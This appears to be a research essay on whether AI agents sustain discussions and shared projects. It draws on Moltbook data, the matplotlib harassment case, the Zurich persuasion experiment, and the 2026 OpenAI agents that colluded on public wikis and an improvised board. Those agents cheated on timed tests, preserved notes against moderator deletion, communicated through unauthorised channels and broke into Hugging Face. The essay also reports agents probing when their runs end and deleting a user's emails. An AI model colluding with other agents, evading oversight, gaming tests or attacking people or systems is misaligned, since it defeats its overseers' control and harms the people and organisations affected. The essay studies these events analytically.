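The objection is probably right about the model alone. None of these experiments shows a model registering seconds directly, and the large errors when time cues were removed suggest that it relies on text. But what an agent can accomplish or damage depends on whether it acts at the right moment, and a clock is enough for that if the agent checks it early enough and changes its behaviour accordingly. Many of the older models failed to change their behaviour. Astra usually checks the clock in time and adjusts when a user gives it an explicit duration, though stopping on time is simpler than noticing that a fact is out of date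 or that a negotiating partner needs a better offer.

A harness can do much of the timekeeping. It can put the time in every context, wake the agent on schedule and stop it at a fixed limit. For the forum agent, a timer that fires at 17:00 on Friday is slightly too late, because writing the summary takes time. If the agent expects to need 10 minutes but its forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2.9, as Astra's are, it could easily need 29 minutes, so the timer should fire by about 16:30.

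Removing an agent's clock would not reliably keep it from timing its actions, since it could still learn a good deal about the time from file dates, tool reports and even the length of the transcript. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call control over running time "dual-use" because it makes agents easier to direct, but an agent could also use it for its own purposes. In 2026, some agents apparently tried to find out when their runs would end.

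## Whether agents take part in discussion on open forums

An agent that has good notes and a clock, and writes excellent first comments, could still be a poor participant in a discussion. Suppose the forum agent posts advice on Monday about converting old files, and on Tuesday someone replies that the method corrupts images. The agent has to notice the reply, either through a notification or by checking for replies. It then has to return to the thread, know what it wrote on Monday and why, and work out whether the objection is right. It should change its advice if the objection is right, and otherwise keep its position and explain why.

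Public data cover noticing and returning much better than remembering and changing one's mind.

### Moltbook's first week

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, and people are supposed only to watch. An owner installs instructions that add Moltbook to the agent's periodic check, called its heartbeat. At each check, the agent downloads a list of steps from the site and follows it. The site had 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Far fewer wrote anything. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found about 175,000 distinct agents in two months of data.

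*Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether these agents converse, and covers the week to 4 February. For each of 223,316 comments, Eziz checked whether anyone replied directly and how long the first reply took. The share with a reply was 9.4% within five minutes, rising to only 9.8% within an hour. Among comments that got a reply, the median wait was 4.55 seconds.

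Eziz calculated the same measures for a sample of Reddit threads from the same days:

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that got a direct reply during the study | 9.6% | 36.2% |
| Median time to the first reply, if one came | 4.55 seconds | 39 minutes |
| Average depth of a thread's deepest comment | 1.38 | 2.17 |

The 9.6% is slightly below the one-hour figure because it includes comments from the last hour of data, which had less time to attract a reply. A comment on the post has depth 1, a reply to that comment has depth 2, and so on. On Moltbook, the median thread stopped at depth 1. Among pairs of accounts where one had replied to the other in a thread, only 1.0% had replied to each other.

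The re-entry rate probably overstates how often agents return to a discussion. In the average thread, 19.5% of comments came from accounts that had already commented there, but the median thread lasted only about two and a half minutes, so most of these accounts had probably never left. An agent that posts three comments in one run counts as re-entering twice, even though it didn't have to remember anything or start a new run.

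The replies were also oddly fast, since an agent that checks the site every few hours will rarely do so within five seconds of a comment. Software that was already running, or that the site alerted to a mention, probably wrote many of the fast replies. They also came mostly from general and casual communities. In technical communities, 1.7% of comments got a reply, and the median wait was 104 seconds.

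The Reddit comparison is rough. Eziz's Reddit sample comes from six communities about programming, data and AI, whereas about 85% of the Moltbook comments were in casual communities. Eziz also had to drop 1,570 Reddit comments with missing identifiers, leaving 9,878. Matching threads by topic, hour and early activity produced 813 pairs, only 2.3% of the Moltbook threads. The Reddit threads in these pairs were still 1.19 levels deeper on average and lasted 8.6 hours longer. The difference in depth is therefore probably real, but a better sample could change its size a lot.

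### Why conversations stop at the third turn

A simple model of branching shows how little of Moltbook's activity was back-and-forth. Suppose each post attracts $\mu_0$ direct comments on average, and each comment attracts $\mu$ replies, at every depth. The expected number of comments in a thread is then

$\mathbb{E}[N] = \mu_0(1 + \mu + \mu^2 + \dots) = \dfrac{\mu_0}{1-\mu}$

If $\mu$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and a thread could keep growing. Eziz found $\mu_0 = 5.57$ and estimated a decay of 0.154 from how rarely threads reached greater depths. Using the decay as $\mu$ gives $5.57/(1 - 0.154) \approx 6.6$ comments per thread; the observed figure was 6.43.

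This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because nearly all comments are in the first layer, which the calculation takes straight from the data. The model fits deeper layers poorly. Comments at depth 1 received 0.153 replies each, close to the assumed rate, but those at depth 2 received only 0.008, about a nineteenth as many. Adding up the layers with these counts gives $5.57 \times (1 + 0.153 + 0.153 \times 0.008) \approx 6.43$, which has to match the observed average because it counts the same comments in another way.

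The drop after depth 2 matters more than the total. If the forum agent gives advice at depth 1 and someone objects at depth 2, the agent's answer would be at depth 3. Moltbook had only about eight replies at that depth for every thousand comments that could have received one. Agents often responded to a post and sometimes to a comment, but they almost never answered a reply.

### Later data from Moltbook

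Moltbook changed quickly, so a pattern from its first week might not have lasted. Other studies cover different periods and define their measures differently:

| Study | Period | Shape of discussion | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 93.5% of comments got no reply | 19.7% |
| Eziz | 28 January to 4 February | 90.4% of comments got no reply | 1.0% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | In 85.6% of conversations, no reply got a reply | 3.3% |
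| Ayan | 27 January to 29 March | 93.4% of comments were directly on the post | 2.7% |

The reciprocity figures are hard to compare because Eziz required two accounts to reply to each other within one thread, while Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted an exchange as mutual even if the two replies were in unrelated threads. Holtz's criterion is easier to meet by chance on a site with only about 6,000 active agents, some of which commented on nearly everything. The flatness figures depend less on such choices, and all four studies found very flat discussions.

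Ayan's main finding is that 62.8% of posts were short pieces of code that claimed units of a cryptocurrency token and weren't meant for discussion. Hardly anyone replied to them. Without these posts, the share of posts with at least one comment rises from 28% to 61%. But reciprocity stays at about 2.7% even among the ordinary posts, so the token posts explain much of the lack of comments but not the lack of back-and-forth conversation.

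In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads. They cite earlier research in which Reddit authors took part in roughly 30% to 40% of theirs. Authors have the strongest reason to return because the replies are addressed to them.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that threads mostly became wider as they grew. Depth grew roughly as $n^{0.1}$ and width as $n^{1.1}$, where $n$ is the size of the thread, so a thread ten times as large would be about 1.3 times as deep and 12.6 times as wide. Still, about 87% of threads with at least 25 comments had some nesting, so agents did sometimes reply to each other in larger threads.

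The comments were usually relevant. Ayan measured the similarity in meaning between posts and their comments and got 0.182 for real pairs and 0.117 for random ones. But a comment can share a post's subject without responding to its claims. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no argumentative connection, meaning neither support nor attack, in 64.6% of cases, and conflict in only 0.01%.

Disagreement was also scarcer on Moltbook than on PTT, a Taiwanese forum for people. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) looked at threads that discussed somebody's conduct and had at least three relevant replies. Someone challenged the prevailing judgement in 65.5% of these threads on PTT but only 27.8% on Moltbook. The Moltbook figure comes from just 36 threads, but shorter threads alone can't explain a gap this wide.

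By summer, discussions on Moltbook still looked more like broadcasting than conversation. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) collected 17.7 million Moltbook comments up to 31 July and compared them with Reddit in 2008, when it was similarly young. Reddit had more mutual exchanges and more chains of replies. Only about a quarter of active Moltbook accounts ever commented, compared with 41% on Reddit.

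Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues (2026) found more sustained contact in some threads. In *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, they examined about 50,000 comments for language that invites a response, such as a direct question. When comments included such language, the original author returned more often and the same two accounts had repeated exchanges more often. This is only a correlation, and owners who set up sociable agents might get both more questions and more returns. Still, it suggests that some agents can continue a conversation when a comment invites them to reply.

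### Who wrote the famous posts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues from the timing of posts that people were behind most of this. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will do so at irregular ones. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation,

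$CV = \dfrac{\sigma}{\mu}$

where $\mu$ is now the average interval between an account's posts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those intervals. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were in the autonomous range and 55% in the human one.

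Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six famous themes. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion started with irregular accounts. Hostility to humans started with an account in the middle range, but that theme's share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a security breach forced owners to log their agents in again. Li therefore attributes four of the six themes to people. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, and the origin of the talk about secret languages was unclear.

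The timing evidence has serious weaknesses. An agent that wakes on schedule can decide for itself whether to post, so its posts can be irregular without any human involvement. If it wakes every four hours and posts at a random fifth of its checks, its score is $\sqrt{1-0.2} \approx 0.89$, which is above the range Li classifies as autonomous. Other signs of human involvement don't support the classification either. In Li's first version, dated 7 February, account ownership and promotional content were both associated with irregular timing, but neither was five days later, when Li had more data.

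The main remaining check on the method is the shutdown after the breach, and the accounts of it conflict. Li reports in one place that irregular accounts returned first, and in another that the heartbeat agents did. Li gives the shutdown's length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. The archive that Eziz used has no gap of more than 11.2 hours between posts that week. If the site was down for 44 hours, that gap alone would give an agent that posted every four hours for ten days a score of about 1.1, and the method would count the agent as human-influenced unless the calculation left the gap out.

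The evidence that people could fake posts, and did, is better. Li reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people's accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the news site 404 Media found anyone could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. The famous posts are therefore poor evidence of agents' goals, even if Li's method cannot show who wrote each one. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public records alone can't establish how far Moltbook's agents acted on their own decisions. The same doubt applies to the ordinary comments counted in the studies of replies.

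### Models, schedules, ranking or owners

Poor conversational ability is the least convincing explanation for the flat threads. Language models hold long conversations with people every day, and in Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5.1 agents nearly always reached a deal when the limit was on messages instead of time. The harness in those negotiations sent each agent the other's latest message and prompted it to respond, while an agent on Moltbook had to find replies to its comments itself.

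The heartbeat and its list of steps probably explain more. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe an agent that checks the feed, may comment or post, and moves on. They used archived copies of the site's instructions to identify six changes and compared behaviour before and after. Rate limits and content filters had immediate effects. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the list. If returning to old threads isn't a step, few agents will do it. Moltbook was changing in other ways too, so these comparisons don't prove that the instructions caused every shift.

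Eziz looked for the heartbeat in the combined timing of all comments and found hardly any sign of a four-hour cycle. The concentration was 0.03, on a scale from 0 (comments spread evenly over the cycle) to 1 (all comments at the same point in it). Thousands of agents that each wake every four hours, but started at different times, would also produce an even spread, so this result doesn't count against the heartbeat as an explanation.

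Ranking could have a similar effect to the instructions. Li found that 86% of first contacts between agents happened on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, which suggests that agents mostly saw whatever was new. If so, an old thread would drop out of view even after a new reply. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted their content towards patterns that earned upvotes, so ranking may affect what they write as well as what they see. Zerhoudi and colleagues also had difficulty retrieving deeply nested comments through Moltbook's interface for programs, and agents that used the same interface may have had trouble reading them.

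Owners' settings matter too. Some owners set up agents only to claim tokens. Four accounts, probably controlled by one person, wrote about a third of the comments in Li's data up to 5 February, nearly all on a single day. In Eziz's data, comments from accounts that an owner had formally claimed got replies within an hour 19.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for unclaimed accounts. This difference is uncertain because a few busy accounts and threads could explain it. Di Ciocco and colleagues point out that outsiders generally don't know which model, prompt or memory system an account uses. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) instead interviews owners, asking among other things how their agents' latest posts came about.

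Thousands of agents on Moltbook, as their owners and the site had set them up, rarely sustained a discussion. This is much weaker evidence about whether the same models could do so with notifications, good notes and a reason to return. The changes that followed new instructions suggest that many could do better.

### Persuading people on r/changemyview

Agents have also posted on forums where people expect to talk to other people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users did not know that AI had written the comments. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed a user's age, gender and politics from old posts so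 that the reply could use this information. The community's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

On r/changemyview, users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to a circulated draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as the human baseline. That baseline included people who had quickly written a sentence or two, so the result doesn't show that the models were more persuasive than a person who was trying hard.

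The experiment is good evidence that a model can write a persuasive comment, but weak evidence that it can take part in a discussion. The researchers chose where the accounts would post and reviewed each comment. A delta records only that the user's position changed, so an account that argued a fixed position and ignored every good objection could still earn many deltas.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

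A case from February 2026 comes closer to participation. An OpenClaw agent with the account name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a human contributor behind every change and had set this task aside for newcomers. The agent looked into Shambaugh's contributions and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and protecting his territory. It then linked to the post in the discussion of its code. After others objected, it published an apology.

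The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to set up scheduled jobs that checked for mentions of its account and responded to them. They also gave it a file describing its personality, which included an instruction not to back down when it was right. After that, the operator mostly sent short messages that left decisions to the agent. The operator denied asking for the attack or reading it before it appeared.

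If this is true, the agent chose its target, did the research, and wrote and published the post alone. The operator provided the general task, the accounts, the combative personality and the habit of checking for replies, then left the agent unsupervised. Nobody outside can confirm this, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it. Shambaugh found that the account had been active day and night for more than two days and had published the attack several hours into that stretch, so a person was probably not typing everything, but a single private message could have prompted the post.

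The agent noticed a rejection, connected it to its earlier work and returned to respond. Moltbook's agents seldom did this, and the scheduled check for mentions is a likely reason for the difference. The agent may have apologised because it accepted the criticism, or because its model tends to apologise when people are angry. The case also shows that an agent can take an active part in a discussion and make it much worse.

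### How to test for real participation

A good test would run the same model in several harnesses, with and without notifications and stored notes. Each agent would post its view on a forum and then stop running. Someone would then post an objection, and the experimenters would count the agent as returning to the discussion only if it did so in a later run. This would exclude the quick bursts of comments that raised Moltbook's re-entry figures.

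To check whether the agent had read the objection, the experimenters could run two copies of the thread with different objections in the same place. A judge who saw only the agent's answers would try to match each one to its objection. If the answers were generic, such as "great point", the judge would do no better than chance.

Changing position is the hardest part to measure, because an agreeable agent will give way to anyone. Half the objections should therefore be sound and half should contain a definite mistake. The score would be

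$U = P(\text{revises} \mid \text{sound objection}) - P(\text{revises} \mid \text{mistaken objection})$

An agent scores 0 if it always gives in or if it never does. An agent that revises its view after 80% of sound objections and 70% of mistaken ones scores only 0.1, though it would seem open-minded to anyone who saw only its responses to the sound ones. People should take the same test, since many human commenters also never return to a thread or change their minds.

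Moltbook and similar sites could record whether each comment was triggered by a heartbeat, a mention or a message from the owner. Researchers could then measure how often agents return without a person's prompting, instead of guessing from the timing of their posts.

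## Groups of agents that kept shared projects going in 2026

On Moltbook, agents almost never answered replies. But between May and July 2026, agents that belonged to OpenAI, or said they did, kept up exchanges that nobody had asked for, first on public wikis and then on a message board they improvised inside OpenAI's network. In both cases they were trying to cheat on a test, and in July they also broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. These cases are the best evidence so far on whether a group of agents can keep a project going after individual members stop running.

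### A dormant wiki and a timed test

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen made the first case public on 4 September, in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts, most of them on DSE wiki, a German-language site with only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were supposed to read the web but not write on it.

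Their task was to look up figures online and answer a series of questions, usually five. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then waited about 43 minutes without knowing what came next, and had 65 seconds to answer the second. An agent that learned the next question early could use the wait to prepare. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes how an agent that had reached the fourth question would write down the questions and its answers so that an agent still on the second could prepare.

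No run could take its memories into another, and the median time between an agent's first and last edit was two hours. The pages lasted much longer. The wiki's moderator eventually deleted almost all of them, but at the median only after about 15 days, or 180 times as long as a typical agent was active. Agents also overlapped. On 16 June alone, 505 new names appeared among those working on the timed test. If they arrived evenly over the day and each stayed two hours, the average number present was

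$N = \lambda L = \dfrac{505}{24} \times 2 \approx 42$

where $\lambda$ is the number of arrivals per hour and $L$ is the length of a stay. So a newcomer would usually have found both old notes and other agents at work.

The agents also looked after the notes. On 19 June, one noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ" and told readers in a notice where to find it if the original was deleted. In effect, the agents had built the memory store they lacked and were maintaining it for future agents.

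Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, asks how so many separate runs found the same obscure site. He suggests that the agents may have been in training, which could have stored the wiki's address in the model's weights. If so, the weights carried part of the group's project from run to run. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Von Arx and her colleagues could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

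### How long it lasted and how many took part

Accounts give different dates partly because they start from different events. Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on DSE wiki on 24 May, when they began posting lists of useful links. They began openly messaging each other on 16 June. Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. The open cooperation therefore lasted about a week, although *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* gives six weeks for the posts as a whole.

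These dates may still change. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites, and Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new finds included activity before and after the original period.

News reports mention 3,700 names, while De Marzo and colleagues analysed 13,661 stored edits under 3,099 names. Only 1,201 of those names ever appeared on a page about the timed test, and they account for 5,929 edits. Many of the others only posted links, including 753 names that first appeared on 18 June. The number of names may also differ from the number of agents, because a run could rename itself and several runs could pick the same generic name. "About a thousand agents helping each other with a test" is therefore a fairer description than "thousands of agents in conversation".

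### Habits that outlived the agents

De Marzo and colleagues reconstructed what was visible on the wiki before each edit and found that agents mostly copied it. A page that filled a fifth of the recent-changes list attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing among the listed pages. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten new names did too.

Wording followed the same pattern. Suppose two forms, A and B, compete, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. If a share $\rho$ of the uses already on the page are A, the probability that the next agent writes A is

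$P(A \mid \rho) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho$

Here $\mu_A$ is the chance that an agent writes A after seeing only B, and $\mu_B$ is the chance that it writes B after seeing only A. Their sum averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capitalization. The second figure is higher because models already have biases toward certain typographic forms.

The formula shows how a custom can outlast the agents that started it. If each generation of agents reads only the previous generation's text, any departure from the models' long-run preference is multiplied by $1-\mu_A-\mu_B$ per generation. After ten generations, 39% of the departure remains for a coined term ($0.91^{10}$) and 4% for a typographic habit ($0.72^{10}$). On the real wiki, older text stayed on the page, so customs probably faded more slowly.

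Copying explains how agents wrote on the wiki better than why they wrote there. De Marzo and colleagues built models that contain no goals but still reproduce how agents clustered on pages and which words they used. The models don't explain why an agent spent part of a timed test writing down answers for others. The analysis also relies on what agents could have read, because the wiki did not log what they actually read.

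### Questions and answers on the July board

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the second case. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board in five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

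OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, and some had enough budget to run for days. Many of the exercises turned out to be impossible. An agent stuck on one of these started the message board on the evening of 8 July with a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

METR counted about 19,000 questions or requests during the period, 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, and 6,700 that reported results. Of the approximately 63,000 messages that were not files, nearly 25,000 named a particular recipient. METR does not report how many of these were answered, so the proportion can't be compared directly with Moltbook's reply rate.

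Individual exchanges are more convincing. In one, an agent asked another for a technique it believed the other had developed. The second agent replied that its technique was for a different program, but offered to review the first agent's work and listed what it would need to see. It had understood the question, corrected a false assumption in it and moved the discussion forward, which seldom happened in conversations on Moltbook.

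Agents could also change each other's plans. One wanted to email an outside researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the board to approve or veto the plan. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

### Assignments, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the board started, a new agent joined with the same exercise as the founder and far more of its budget left. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent a dossier of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer then skipped an inspection that the dossier described as complete. A good handover should prevent repeated work in this way, but this was an easier test than reviving a project from notes alone, because the founder was still running and could answer questions.

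The newcomer soon became the board's main coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and that its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Agents often passed on parts of the work, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share of agents could be from about 17% to 48%.

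Agents needed rules for the things they shared. An agent could post HOLD to tell others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a proposed action. In one team, a file disappeared while the agent in charge of it, B, was not responding. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated because only B was supposed to write the file. D looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D and took over again.

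The rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky proposal and went ahead when none came. Another complained that someone had changed shared files despite its HOLD.

New customs also spread unevenly. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox on the board never received a message in it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too crowded. A third agent copied yet another mailbox seven minutes after that mailbox appeared, and the copy eventually collected 124 entries. By 13 July, METR counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes.

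Some agents put the group's project ahead of their own assignment. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but could give the others information. One promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it finally agreed, though METR did not confirm that it followed through. A commitment can last for hours on such a board, partly because other agents remember it.

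Shared beliefs could also be wrong. Agents sometimes lost recent work when their computing environment reset. After two waves of resets, one agent predicted when the next wave would come and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no resets happened at that time.

### What remained when agents stopped

The resets also returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Other agents began saving copies of their notes on the board. They used it as an external memory, as the forum agent used its notes and a thread, except that other agents could act on the notes in the meantime.

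At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, probably because something outside them ended their runs. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity on the board fell sharply even though its messages were still there, so a large store of notes was not enough to keep the project going at the same pace. The drop doesn't show how much the loss of coordinators mattered, because fewer agents would write fewer messages anyway and the attack had also produced little that helped with the exercises.

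The project continued. On 13 July, another agent was coordinating work and had begun to sign its messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys for such signatures. METR saw a later group of agents rediscover the board and adopt the practice, but did not investigate that group because it was active outside the dates the investigation covered.

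A group can also seem to persist when a new one has formed in its place. OpenAI found and closed an earlier board in early July, and Fortune (2026) described the agents as persistent because another board soon appeared. But METR reports that OpenAI had erased the old messages on 6 July and that the agents METR studied started on 7 July or later, so the new board did not continue from the old one's notes. More likely, similar models in a similar situation had the same idea again, perhaps helped by training.

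It is also unclear whether the wiki influenced the July board. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the wiki explains why the July agents began their messages with "zz". METR's explanation is that the agents' tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top, and that the board's founder may have got the idea from an existing folder whose name began with "zz". Von Arx and her colleagues believe that the two groups of agents were distinct.

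### What the investigators could not check

About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators could not query the internal model, so they could not rerun it with a different task or a shorter budget to see whether a board would form again. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, most of which it had found by searching for agents that used the board. Those agents were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI launched, and the transcripts can't show how many others would have joined if they had found the board.

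GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR warns that Sol made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, calls the investigation a real-world test of using AI against rogue AI and says it fell short. METR answers that people could not have analysed so much material in the time available. METR sorted messages by type using fixed text patterns, so the message counts depend less on Sol's judgement than the accounts of individual agents do.

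OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with METR, and could remove non-public details from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about the text, but it stands by its conclusions. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the July attack and kept it out of the investigation. He considers the omission important because the wiki agents had been assigned harmless web searches, so a board could form without a dangerous assignment.

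OpenAI agrees with METR on the main point, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that its models communicated through unauthorised channels and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. It has said less about the wiki. According to tbreak, OpenAI disputed that the activity was a hacking attempt and said it could not respond properly before reading the researchers' report. Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had resisted one.

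Both detailed records are of OpenAI's agents. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the behaviour is probably not unique to OpenAI, but these two cases can't show how common it is.

### Why these boards differed from Moltbook

| | Moltbook | The wiki from 16 June | The July board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whatever each owner chose | The same timed tests | Similar hacking exercises, many of them impossible |
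| Time active | Often a short check every few hours | About two hours | Up to several days |
| Models | Many, mostly unknown | Apparently OpenAI's, not identified | Mostly one internal model |
| What other agents could offer | Conversation and upvotes | Answers to coming questions | Methods that might work for everyone |

The wiki is most useful as evidence for the second row. Its agents were active for only about two hours but still built up a record that later agents used, so a shared project can last without long runs. Sustained argument may require them. About four in five of the wiki's task pages had fewer than five names, and much of the writing was answers left for others, whereas agents on the July board questioned and corrected each other for days.

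A shared task probably matters a great deal for cooperation. On the wiki, the agents that only posted links had no group of fellow test-takers to help and did not join the cooperation. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because De Marzo and colleagues sorted agents by the pages they wrote on. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, agents spent considerably more time on the board discussing the hardest exercises. That fits the idea that agents talk when they need something from each other, though agents with impossible exercises also had more time to talk.

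Newer models could plausibly explain why these projects kept going, but nobody has been able to isolate their effect. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the internal model "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". An agent trained to collaborate might have kept a discussion going on Moltbook as well. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part in the shared projects, so the special training was not essential for joining in, but the internal model's agents dominated the board they joined.

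OpenAI scored each agent separately, so they did not share a reward, but a method that worked on every exercise would have helped them all. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scoring, while 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Self-interest cannot explain why some agents gave up their own chances, or why some sent information they would never see used. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration, which could explain both behaviors.

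To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task, researchers would have to put the same model both on an open forum with no shared assignment and on a board where every participant faces the same test. They can no longer do this with the model that wrote most of the July messages, because OpenAI has deactivated it and closed it to research.

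## How limits on persistence bear on autonomous harm

In 2025, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. According to METR's review of the argument, one reason Anthropic gave was that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous action. Anthropic was writing about one model, and models have since improved a great deal on long tasks. The more general argument is that serious harm requires a lasting purpose, that models lack one, that harnesses do not reliably supply it, and that none of this will change soon.

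Harms differ greatly in how much persistence they need:

| Harm | How long the effort must last | What agents have done | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single destructive or hurtful action | Minutes | Deleted a user's emails, published a personal attack | How often this happens |
| Breaking into a company's network | Hours | Taken over a hardened simulated network | Whether they could do it against active defenders |
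| A coordinated attack | Days | Broken into Hugging Face | How long it would have lasted under supervision |
| Surviving without human support | Months | Completed parts of the task in tests | Whether any agent can do all of it |

### Single actions

An OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's emails within minutes, and an agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer in one blog post. Neither harm required the agent to keep a goal for days. The severity of such an action depends mostly on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo the damage. For example, deleting a folder could ruin a small company that has no backup, but is otherwise a nuisance.

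The number of accidents also depends on how much people use agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 200 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 destroys something important. That makes two such accidents a day, even if no agent remembers anything from the day before.

### Hours inside a simulated company

The best evidence on harms that take hours comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Experts had reviewed the network's security, and its designers had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

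| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78%. Its fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's slower runs are better evidence of persistence, because in at least six of them the agent worked towards one goal for 42.6 hours or longer and reached it. Those runs are hard to reconcile with the claim that an agent can't keep to a purpose, at least when someone has assigned the purpose and nothing in the environment gives it a reason to stop.

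Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. This difference in speed affects the ranking of harms, because an intrusion that takes one model almost two days takes a better model less than a day. As models become more capable, a harm needs less persistence, so an agent could become more dangerous without getting better at sustaining long efforts.

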